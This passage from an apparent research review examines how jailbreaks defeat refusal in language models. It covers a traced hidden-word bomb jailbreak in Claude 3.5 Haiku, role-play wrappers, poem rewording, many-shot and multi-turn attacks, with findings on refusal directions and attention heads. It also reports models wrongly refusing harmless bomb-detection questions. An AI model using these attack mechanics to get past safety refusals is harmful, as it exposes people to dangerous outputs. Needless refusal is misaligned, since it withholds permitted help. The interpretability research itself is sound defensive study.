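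A contest is more plausible for the attack that Deng and colleagues studied. Yin and colleagues measured the heads at the end of the prompt, before any prefill, so a prefill can't have suppressed the compromised heads at that point. Both processes may occur in one jailbreak. *HARC* found that DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, lowers the refusal signal while the model reads the prompt. The signal returns strongly while the model is answering, too late to stop the answer.

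The three head studies all include Llama-2-7B, but they identify heads in different layers. Deng and colleagues found their most influential heads mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27, He and colleagues chose heads in layers 21 and 26, and Yin and colleagues searched only the first 15 layers. Methods that measure direct effects on the next word tend to find late heads, while tracing the refusal direction backwards can only find earlier ones. Recording all of these heads during both a prefill and a prompt-based attack would show whether the attacks work differently or whether the researchers were looking in different places.

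## A hidden-word jailbreak traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models, measured at one or two points in an answer. Lindsey and colleagues instead took a single jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and followed it word by word until the model refused.

Claude 3.5 Haiku immediately refuses a plain request for instructions to make a bomb. In the jailbreak, the same request disguises the word "bomb" so that the model has to spell it out. This only partly works. The model spells out the word and starts to explain, but after one sentence it writes that it can't give detailed instructions.

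### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that led a model to choose a particular word. A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features that often represent recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and calculated how much each raised or lowered the activity of other features and the model's score for the chosen word. They dropped the weak links and grouped features with similar meanings.

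The graph for the plain request shows refusal building up in steps. Features for bombs combine with the verb "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for dangerous requests. These feed into the general features for harmful requests and refusal, which make "I" more likely as the opening word.

The replacement only approximates the real model, so each graph is a hypothesis. To test it, the team turned features up or down in the real model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

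### Spelling a word without representing it

Under the jailbreak, the first word the model writes is "bomb", but the graph shows that it had not decoded the word when it failed to refuse. Separate groups of features each decoded part of the spelling and made outputs containing that part more likely. These effects added up to produce the right word, but the parts were never combined into a representation of a bomb. This explanation fits the model's mistakes. It had about a 10% chance of getting the first three letters right and the ending wrong, which would be strange if it already represented the word.

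At this stage, nothing had triggered refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5 models, the main trigger is the token naming the harmful thing, and the refusal signal builds on the tokens just after it. A prompt that disguises the harmful word doesn't contain that token.

### The request comes together late

Once the model had written "bomb", it could use the word as context, but it still didn't refuse. The two most plausible features for harmful requests or refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of the peak levels they reached for the plain request. The next few words came mainly from copying and simple grammar, and the graphs for those words show no strong path towards refusal.

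The team hypothesizes that the attention heads failed to combine the two halves of the request because they were in different places. The user's message asked how to make something, and the model's answer contained "bomb". The features for making a bomb became active only when the model restated the request at the start of its explanation. They then reached roughly 80% of their level for the plain request.

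To test this, the team activated one of those features earlier, on the word "bomb", at ten times its later strength. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. The team also tried features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts, at a range of strengths, but these raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most.

Restoring refusal is usually weak evidence about what a jailbreak changed, but this experiment is more informative because activating features for the word alone had much less effect than activating one for the whole request. The result therefore probably isn't just a general disturbance. The later stages of refusal evidently still worked but were missing an input. However, ten times the normal strength is a large intervention, and the result comes from one feature on one prompt.

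Zhang and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, internal states for harmful and benign conversations overlapped at the end of the prompt. The states separated more clearly as the answer grew longer, when measured at template tokens the researchers inserted, so harm disguised in the prompt can become detectable as the model writes a harmful answer.

### Waiting for the end of the sentence

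After restating the request, the model was more likely to continue than to refuse. It had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and then refusing. If we treat that as the total chance of refusal in the made-up formula from earlier, the compliance score c exceeds the refusal score r by ln 19, or about 3.

One word later, the model still avoided complying in about 30% of completions, mentioning only a general category of materials and declining to say more. Declining became much less likely after it had named a specific ingredient. The team examined the plausible alternatives at each later word and found that, whichever one the model chose, it would very probably keep listing ingredients until the end of the clause or sentence.

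Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), attributes this partly to a conflict between grammatical coherence and safety. Once a sentence has begun, many features push the model to finish it grammatically and consistently, even if it has detected that it should refuse. The effect resembles a prefill attack, except that the model wrote the opening itself. The request also asked how to make something, which activated features related to recipes, and these features contributed to the compliance.

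The model refused at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, features for harmful requests combined with features for a new sentence to produce "However", which led into the refusal.

The team tested this by switching off the new-sentence features. When they held the model's attention patterns fixed, it mostly refused directly instead of writing "However". When they let the attention patterns change in response, the model went on complying. So the new sentence seems to enable refusal mainly by changing where the model attends. The graphs can't explain this change because they take the attention patterns as given.

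Two other observations support the idea that sentence endings matter. The jailbreak worked somewhat better when the answer had no punctuation. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a different kind of attack, refusals were more likely after a sentence had ended.

### Two explanations for one answer

Both accounts fit this jailbreak, at different moments. When the model wrote its first word, the refusal signal was weak because the model had not recognised the request as harmful. This is a form of suppression, although the disguise prevented the signal from arising rather than reducing an existing one. After the model restated the request, it had recognised the harm but continued because it had already begun the sentence, as the priming account describes.

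The evidence for the second half is less conclusive. The 80% figure is for features that represent making a bomb, so it measures recognition of the harm rather than the strength of refusal. The refusal signal may have been strong in the middle of the sentence but outweighed. Or it may have stayed weak until the sentence ended and attention shifted, in which case some suppression continued during the answer. A difference of 3 between c and r is compatible with both possibilities, but the experiment with the new-sentence features makes the second worth taking seriously.

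### A disguise that backfired

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a failed version of the jailbreak in the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results. This version used a lighter disguise. By also asking a harmless question about detecting bombs, they found that the lighter disguise made the model more likely to refuse than the plain wording did. They had expected it to bring the model closer to complying, though not enough to make it comply.

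| Wording | How to make a bomb | How to detect a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Refuses | Answers |
| Lighter disguise | Refuses | Refuses |
| Original disguise | Starts to answer, then refuses | Answers |

In the graph for the failed jailbreak, the refusal barely depended on the verb "make". This led the researchers to run a test they had not planned, in which they made the question harmless by replacing "make" with "detect". The model still refused, as they would expect if the graph was right.

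The model's refusal of the harmless question also contained a mistake. It said that it didn't give advice about creating explosives, although nobody had asked for such advice. Chen and Lindsey traced the word "creating" to the concept of a bomb and to features for refusing. The model had already begun a sentence about what it does not do, and making bombs was a plausible way to complete it.

They tested this by suppressing each source in turn. When they strongly suppressed the refusal features, the model completed the sentence with "bomb detection", the actual subject of the question. When they suppressed the features for saying "bomb", it named an activity unrelated to bombs that Claude also refuses to help with.

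The same pressure to continue that kept the model explaining in the original jailbreak therefore also kept it refusing here once a refusal had begun, even though the question was harmless. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that even base models rarely give harmful answers once someone has written the start of a refusal for them. It also supports the priming account, because the pressure appears even when there is no harmful answer to produce.

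The graph does not explain why the model began to refuse. One feature for "bomb" seemed to promote refusal, but it was more active on the plain question about detecting bombs, which the model answered. When Chen and Lindsey looked for other causes, they mostly reached error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce and cannot be interpreted. They speculate that the lighter disguise resembles jailbreaks that Claude learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this.

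The failed version also complicates the explanation of the successful one, because the researchers found no features specific to making a bomb behind this refusal. Activating those features therefore can't be the only way to trigger a refusal. Some feature labels were also unreliable. One feature that seemed from its published examples to be about making bombs also responded to usernames and slang containing the word "bomb". The main case relies on distinguishing "bomb" from "making a bomb", so a wrong label could matter a great deal. The experiment that activated the two kinds of feature separately partly addresses this concern, since they had different effects whatever their labels.

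### What later tracing adds

The detailed account is based on one prompt, and a small change can alter the outcome. When the team replaced one word of the disguise, the model was very likely to refuse right after restating the request. The team also says that its graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tries, and that the published cases are the successes. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and newer models may behave differently.

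The largest gap in the explanation is attention, and Anthropic has since developed a way to study it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the score that determines how much one token attends to another into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving out bias and error terms, the score is

score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ,

summed over every pair, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the token that is attending, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the token it might attend to, and wᵢⱼ measures how well the attention head matches the two. A negative w means that the pair reduces attention. They applied the method to simpler tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, rather than to jailbreaks.

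In the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel and colleagues used the same approach to study harmful intent. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but when the user first stated a harmful purpose, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

The model still represented the correct answer. In about 93% of cases, its feature for correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But a refusal feature interacted with features for harm and reduced attention to the right option, so the heads that normally select the answer often selected the wrong one. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The base model answered every question correctly despite the stated purpose, so the effect apparently depends on later training.

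This is the reverse of a jailbreak, because the model withholds information it would normally give. But it shows that refusal in this model can work by changing attention, as it seems to do at the sentence boundary in the bomb case. If refusal often works this way, a graph that holds attention fixed could leave out much of what determines whether the model refuses or continues. Applying the new method to the hidden-word jailbreak would be an obvious next step.

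*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) also traces jailbreaks in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers found a set of connections that leads the model to begin its reply by agreeing when a prompt ends in an optimised suffix. Removing these connections for only the first token raised refusals to as much as 80%, compared with 30% for a random first token.

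*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to be evidence against suppression. The researchers compared attribution graphs for 30 attack prompts, four of which succeeded, with graphs for harmless prompts. Success was associated with larger changes in the strongest paths through the graph (a correlation of 0.46), but not with the loss of what they call safety features (−0.13). They conclude that successful jailbreaks reroute the model's computation rather than simply suppressing safety features.

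Four successes are very few to base this on. A more basic problem is that the attacks were compared with harmless requests, which activate little refusal for an attack to reduce. In 23 of the 30 pairs, the measure of suppression was zero. Wagle and colleagues also removed the three most prominent new features from each successful attack, and refusal never returned. They suggest that the attacks spread their effects across many features. This is possible, but removing the wrong three would give the same result. To test for suppression, they would need to compare each attack with the same harmful request asked plainly, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude.

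## Role-play and rewording: when the model sees the harm and still complies

The hidden-word jailbreak worked at first because Claude had not yet pieced together the dangerous request. Role-play attacks usually state the request openly, alongside instructions to play a character or act out a scene. Other attacks in ordinary language reword the request, for example as a research question or a poem. Neither kind of attack needs an optimised string or control over the start of the model's answer.

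To tell whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and complied anyway, researchers need to measure recognition of harm separately from refusal.

### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

When Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens that follow a request, chat models refused far fewer harmful requests, even though the models still processed the full request. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seemed to form after the request had ended.

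The researchers compared the model's internal states at the last token of the request and at the last template token. A model that behaves as intended refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so its correct responses can't separate harmfulness from refusal. The researchers therefore studied its mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. When the model answered a harmful request, its internal state at the last token of the request resembled its state for other harmful requests, but by the last template token it resembled its state for harmless ones.

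The harmfulness direction is the average state at the end of harmful requests minus the average state at the end of harmless ones. The refusal direction comes from the template tokens. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using reply inversion, the test that Deng and colleagues later adapted for attention heads. In the original version, the model has to reply "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not.

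| Request | Normal reply | Harmfulness direction changed | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The last cell is the most informative. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, the reply would have stayed "Certainly". The "No" for harmless requests is weaker evidence, because the model would have given that reply without the added direction.

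A reader of the team's summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" mostly describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by producing the words models use to refuse. If the direction mainly tracks the words the model is about to produce, its reading could drop whether a jailbreak primes a harmful answer or suppresses refusal, so a drop would not show which had happened.

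This problem affects the harmfulness direction less. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models stopped refusing, but their internal harm judgement hardly changed. Harmfulness directions also differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, as we would expect if many kinds of harm trigger the same response.

The team then measured successful jailbreaks on both scales, including adversarial suffixes, prompt templates and persuasive arguments. The refusal reading was low across the jailbreaks, but the harm reading stayed high for some of them, including persuasion. In Qwen2, a detector that relies on the harm reading still correctly classified 75% of successful persuasion prompts as harmful. In most of these cases, then, the model represented the prompt as harmful, but this did not trigger a refusal.

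### Evidence that perceived harm falls

Ball and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, published in full in March 2026. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and worked mainly with four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They derived their harmfulness direction from pairs of questions, each with a harmful question and a harmless version that ChatGPT had written using most of the same words.

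Effective jailbreaks lowered the reading along this direction in most of the models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Jailbreaks that caused larger drops were not always more successful. A poem-based attack produced one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B, while a role-play prompt called "evil confidant" produced a smaller drop in Qwen1.5 14B and succeeded on 96%.

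The team also tested whether the attacks work partly by lowering perceived harm. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between the model's state with and without the jailbreak, and called the result a jailbreak vector. Subtracting this vector while the model ran should undo the jailbreak's effect, and they tried this on previously successful attacks of other types. They then removed the harmfulness direction from each vector and repeated the test.

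| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without harmfulness | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of previously successful attacks that still worked. Random vectors stopped between a fifth and two fifths of these attacks, so part of every result comes from simply disturbing the model. Removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors eliminated between about half and three quarters of their advantage over random ones, except in MPT 7B, where it eliminated almost none. Lower perceived harm therefore seems to matter in most of these models, but something else in the vectors also restores refusal.

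### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how each team scored perceived harm. Suppose harmful requests average 10 on a scale of perceived harm and harmless ones average 0. If a jailbreak lowers a prompt's score to 6, Ball and colleagues would correctly record a clear fall of 40%. Zhao and colleagues would also be correct to group the prompt with the harmful requests, because 6 is closer to 10 than to 0.

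Where harm is measured probably matters too. Ball and colleagues measured it at the very end of the instruction, close to the tokens where refusal forms. Because states there might encode the decision to refuse, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over every token of the request. The drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B, which suggests that the original measurement partly captured a drop in refusal.

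The choice of layer could have the same effect. Ball and colleagues built their directions in the middle layers. According to *HARC*, a July 2026 study, the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and only separate clearly in the later layers. A harmfulness direction taken from the middle layers may therefore include much of the refusal direction. This explanation is plausible but not established, because *HARC* covers different models from those Ball and colleagues studied.

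The two teams also used different attacks, which may not all work in the same way. Comparing the attacks fairly requires testing them in the same model with the same set of directions.

### Three attacks, three patterns

*HARC* made such a comparison in Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. It took the two directions from the same tokens as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and read both in a late layer where they separate well. It then measured successful examples of three attacks.

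| Attack | Harm reading before the answer | Refusal reading before the answer | Both readings during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (the model plays a persona without rules) | High | Low | High |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack (the request becomes a coding task) | Low | Low | Weaker |

DAN fits the pattern Zhao and colleagues described, in which the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. With CodeAttack, the model treats the prompt much like a harmless one, which looks like what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation.

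PAIR is harder to explain because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active at the template tokens. *HARC* describes all three attacks as suppressing one direction or the other, but an attack that succeeds while the refusal signal is high looks more like priming. The *JailbreakLens* readings for PAIR in Llama-2-7B also looked like priming. The refusal reading in *HARC* might instead reflect some general wariness that doesn't lead to a refusal. *HARC* shows the readings only in charts and tests no interventions on PAIR alone, so it's difficult to choose between these explanations.

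Yin and colleagues combined several kinds of attack in one set. Averaging over attacks with such different patterns can be misleading, so their finding that harm-related activity persists during jailbreaks may fit some of those attacks much better than others.

For DAN and PAIR, both readings became strong during the answer. *HARC* computed new directions for this stage from the first 32 tokens of the answer. The refusal direction contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer to the same kind of prompt, so a harmful answer should normally score low on it. The high refusal scores are therefore surprising, unless those answers also contain warnings or other refusal-like wording. *HARC* took each attack's reading at the token where it peaked, which shows how strong the signals became but not how long they lasted.

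The team conclude that the refusal signal comes too late, because the prompt has already steered the model toward complying. They didn't test this by changing when the signal arrives, but Kwon's prefill experiments support it. Adding the harmfulness direction early in the response restored far more refusals than adding it late. The priming account also predicts that a strong refusal signal can fail to stop an answer already under way, so DAN may involve both suppression and priming.

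For CodeAttack, the team reports a moderate signal in the answer, distinct from that of harmless answers, but elsewhere writes that the model treats the attack as fully benign at both stages. Either way, the model appears to detect less of the harm than with the other two attacks, even while writing the harmful answer.

### How role-play weakens the relay

*HARC* includes one role-play prompt. In August 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues studied role-play in more detail, asking what happens between a model recognising harm and refusing. They wrote four role-play wrappers, with settings such as military intelligence and historical analysis, and put the same requests into each. They paired every harmful request with a benign one that had the same topic and format but no harmful goal. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, refusal rates for harmful requests without a wrapper ranged from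 41.0% to 99.4%. Averaged over the wrappers, they fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

To follow the harm signal, the team subtracted the average state for benign requests from the average for harmful ones. They did this without the wrapper, which gives a reference contrast r, and with it, which gives a contrast δ. The score is

score = (δ · r) / (r · r).

A score of 1 means the wrapper left the contrast intact along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. For example, if r is (4, 0) and δ is (0.5, 1), the score is 2/16, or 0.125. The wrapped harmful and benign requests are then much closer together than the plain ones, and most of the remaining difference lies in a new direction.

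When role-play stopped a model from refusing AdvBench requests, the model still distinguished harmful from benign requests while reading them, but little of that distinction appeared at the template tokens, where the answer begins. In the later layers, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues call this drop safety-relay attenuation.

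One objection is that the template tokens reflect the model's decision to answer or refuse. If the model is going to answer both a harmful request and its benign counterpart, the two should look alike at those tokens, whether role-play weakened refusal or strengthened compliance. But when the model still refused, the scores there were 0.26 to 0.30, higher than when the attack succeeded but far below 1. So the wrapper weakened the usual contrast considerably even when it did not change the decision. This favours suppression, although a model in a role-play might represent its refusal along a different direction, which the score would miss.

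The plain prompts had a short system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, which could have contributed to the difference. Gemma has no system messages, so its prompts didn't differ in this way, and its scores were nearly the same: 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the template tokens.

### What changing the relay does

The team next edited the model's state at the template tokens, before it had written anything. Adding back the missing contrast raised refusal to 100% in the best settings. Removing the contrast from plain requests stopped the model from refusing 96.8% of them in the most effective case. This second edit resembles the one by Arditi and colleagues, but it changed the state at only a few tokens in one layer. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the team used the same requests to compute the directions and to test them.

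They also divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tried all eight combinations. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 38.4 percentage points across models and wrappers, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to the other two raised it by 12.4 points. The scenario and the closing instructions had larger effects together than alone, so probably no single part explains why role-play works.

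Shifting the state at the template tokens towards its average on prompts without the scenario reduced harmful answers in all four models, by 13.2 points in Qwen3-14B and 71.7 points in Gemma. But it also made the models refuse benign requests. In Gemma, refusals rose by 87.4 points for benign requests and 74.6 points for harmful ones. The shift evidently turned on refusal in general and did not reconnect it to the model's judgement of harm.

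To find the components responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, the team replaced component outputs with those from a prompt that lacked the relevant part of the wrapper.

| Part of the wrapper | Component replaced | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Three attention heads in layer 15 | −56.2 points |
| Closing instructions | MLP in layer 10 | −33.3 points |
| Closing instructions | Three attention heads in layer 12 | −29.5 points |

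These results come from requests the team had set aside for testing, and random groups of heads did not reproduce them. The opposite replacement had much less effect. For the closing instructions, giving the heads their role-play output raised harmful answers by only 1.2 points. Changing these heads is therefore a good way to interrupt the attack but rarely causes it alone, so other components must produce much of the effect.

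The MLP and the heads for the closing instructions also seem to work partly independently. On a smaller set of requests, replacing the MLP reduced harmful answers by 40.6 points and replacing the heads reduced them by 34.4, while replacing both together achieved a reduction of 53.1. When the team held the heads at their original output, the MLP's effect did not change, so the MLP does not appear to act through them.

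It is less clear what the scenario heads respond to. The team suspected that the heads distinguish acting out an activity from analysing it. Copying the heads' output from prompts that asked for action into prompts that asked for analysis changed the results substantially, but so did copying it between two wordings of the analysis request. The heads may therefore just be sensitive to wording. Researchers have not yet traced the path from recognised harm to refusal, so the "relay" is still only a proposed link.

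### When the alarming words disappear

Rewording can interfere earlier, so that the model recognises little of the harm in the first place. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) used one model to turn about 1,200 harmful prose requests into poems. Another model, Qwen3-14B, gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose versions and 46.9% of the poems.

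They then added or removed poetic devices one at a time in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Adding rhyme to the prose made 7 of 30 answers unsafe. But in all seven, the rhyme had required replacing an alarming word with a milder one, and they attribute the change to the new word. When they put harmful terms back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the outcomes changed again. Swapping in moderately neutral terms did not have this effect. These tests are small but fit the evidence from Qwen2.5 models that refusal builds on the token that names the harmful thing.

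The team also summarised where the model's attention went and trained probes on the result. The probes could tell poems from prose almost perfectly, but were only modestly good at predicting whether a request in either form would succeed. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that verse changes how the model processes a prompt, largely independently of how it detects harm. Their measurements don't fully support this conclusion because they did not include a harmfulness direction. The attention summary also groups 33 of the model's 40 layers together, so it could easily miss a difference that appears in only a few of them.

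### One mechanism or several

Ball and colleagues found that a vector from one type of jailbreak stops attacks of other types, even when their wording is quite different. In Qwen1.5 14B, the vector from GCG suffixes stopped every attack they tried it on. The vectors also point in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Ball and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared mechanism.

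Some of the similarity has a simpler explanation. Each vector compares a prompt that the model usually answers with one that it refuses, so every vector will contain the difference between answering and refusing, however the jailbreak caused it. The team's control fits this explanation, because translating requests into Italian did not jailbreak the models, and the Italian vector was much less similar to the others. This shows that the similarity is specific to successful jailbreaks, but those jailbreaks could still reach the same outcome in different ways.

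In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether each attempt would succeed. On attack types seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

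Kirch and colleagues also trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and for some attacks the probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral-8B, which they describe as having had no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

Their probes may have learned a shortcut, however. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the best method worked more than 60% of the time and the median method 10%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by identifying the method, which would not help with methods absent from its training data. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures within each method would remove the shortcut. Still, the probes had found something that affects behaviour, since harmful answers to plain requests nearly doubled when the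 team used them to push the model's internal states towards success.

The two sets of results are compatible if jailbreaks start in different ways but mostly end by switching the model from refusing to answering. A probe for jailbreak success has to detect what a particular attack does to the prompt, which can vary a great deal, while subtracting a jailbreak vector only has to reverse the final switch. *HARC* supports the first part of this explanation, because DAN and CodeAttack produce different harm readings but both lower refusal. The role-play experiments support the second, since changing a few template tokens was enough to turn refusal on or off.

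Several mechanisms with a common last step therefore seem to explain jailbreaks better than a single mechanism does. PAIR is the main exception. If the refusal signal under PAIR is as strong as *HARC* reports, at least one widely used attack succeeds without weakening that last step, and priming would have to explain much of its effect.

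## Long contexts, many turns and models that reason first

Some jailbreaks make a model gradually more compliant over a long text, either by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that answers everything or by leading the model through a conversation. Models that reason before answering also write long texts, and this reasoning can influence whether they refuse.

### Hundreds of compliant examples

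Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, put a long invented dialogue in the prompt, in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and ended with the real request. On Claude 2.0, the attack didn't work at all with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. Success followed a power law. With n examples,

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C·n^(−α) + K,

where C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, α sets how quickly the examples help, and K is the limit that the curve approaches.

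Suppose α is 0.5, K is 0 and all requests behave alike. Quadrupling the number of examples then halves the left-hand side. The table shows the chance of a harmful answer for two made-up values of C.

| Examples | C = 10 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% |

If C doubles, the attacker needs four times as many examples, but the attack still works eventually. Anil and colleagues saw roughly this when they followed models through safety training. Training lowered the initial probability of a harmful answer but didn't make the examples less effective at raising it.

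The law supports the priming explanation because it also holds for harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, where there is no refusal to suppress. Models learn these tasks from examples in the prompt, a process called in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from both harmless and harmful examples, as we would expect if many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning.

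The choice of examples matters too. Examples about discrimination alone didn't get the model to answer requests about deception, but examples on a mixture of other topics did. The model seems to infer from the examples what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. If every compliant answer simply weakened refusal, whatever its topic, the discrimination examples should have worked as well.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of inference with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against the assistant being one that answers everything, and each example is twice as likely to come from such an assistant as from a cautious one. After 14 examples, the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favour. If safety training only raises the starting odds against such an assistant, more examples can overcome it.

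All this evidence is behavioural, however, and the examples could produce a similar curve by steadily weakening refusal. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same law in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose internals researchers can examine.

### What the examples change inside the model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the internal states of that model and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the prompt for a fixed harmful request. They plotted these states on the two axes that best captured the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example before the request, the state lay among those for harmful prompts. It moved progressively closer to those for harmless prompts with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and lay among them with 16.

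This looks like suppression, because the change happens before the model starts its answer. But, as in the role-play experiments, the model's state at that point may only reflect that the model is going to comply, however the examples caused it to. The plot also shows only two of thousands of dimensions, and the team didn't test whether either one affects refusal.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the examples to a small amount of harmful fine-tuning. In their formula, the shift in the model's state is approximately

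−(η/N) Σ J gᵢ,

where N is the number of examples, gᵢ is the training gradient for example i, J converts a change in the model's weights into a change in its state, and η is the step size. They define the state after N examples as the state that this training step would produce, so the formula spells out the comparison without proving it. It also divides by N. If the examples have similar gradients, the predicted shift is about the same for 2 examples as for 200 unless η grows, yet the drift they want to explain increases with N.

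They also tried to reverse the attack by adding one example of a refused request to the prompt and varying its position. On HarmBench requests, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time without this example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the real request. Refusals on one set of harmless prompts rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, so the example didn't make the model refuse everything.

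Chen and colleagues suggest that the refusal example moves the model's state at the request back towards the harmful region. An example at the end of the prompt can't do that, because attention runs only backwards, so it must act on the tokens that come after it, including the answer. It seems to prime the model towards refusal, with the model copying the most recent example of how an assistant behaves, much as the models that Lyu and colleagues tested continued a harmful passage inserted after a partial refusal.

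### Does a conversation make the request look harmless?

In a real conversation, the earlier answers are the model's own. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied five successful Crescendo attacks, which start with innocent questions and gradually approach the harmful subject, using Llama-3-8B and a version with extra training against jailbreaks. They kept the final harmful answer the same, varied the number of earlier turns before it, and used a probe to classify each token of that answer as harmful or benign.

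The probe tended to classify fewer tokens as harmful as the input included more of the conversation, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn. When a plain harmful request replaced the conversation, the probe classified many more of the same words as harmful. So the history changes how the model represents its answer.

It is less clear that the model's own answers are responsible. Blocking attention from the final answer to the earlier ones raised the harm reading in some conversations but had much less effect in others. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave almost the same readings as the real exchange, which suggests that the content of the earlier text mattered more than who wrote it.

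The team trained the probe on single exchanges and acknowledges that it may detect some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. Putting an unrelated, harmless conversation before the same answer would show how much of the drop comes from having any earlier conversation.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, concluded nearly the opposite, that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harm. They studied three kinds of multi-turn attack on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and took their harm readings at the end of the user's message. They measured the probability that a harmful conversation scores higher than a benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability rose as the attacks progressed and was generally highest when the model had the full history.

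The two results can both be right. Readings at the end of a user's message show how the model represents the request, while readings on the answer's tokens show how it represents what it is writing. Harmful and benign conversations can also still be easy to tell apart even if the readings for both have fallen.

Husieva and Alvarez may also have measured more than harm. They got their best-performing directions by comparing the last turns of attacks with benign conversations. The directions from different attacks were not very similar, even though the attacks had the same harmful goals, so each direction may partly detect the style of the attack. Later messages in an attack may also be more openly harmful, which would make them easier to identify without any change in how the model judges harm.

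### Refusal during a conversation

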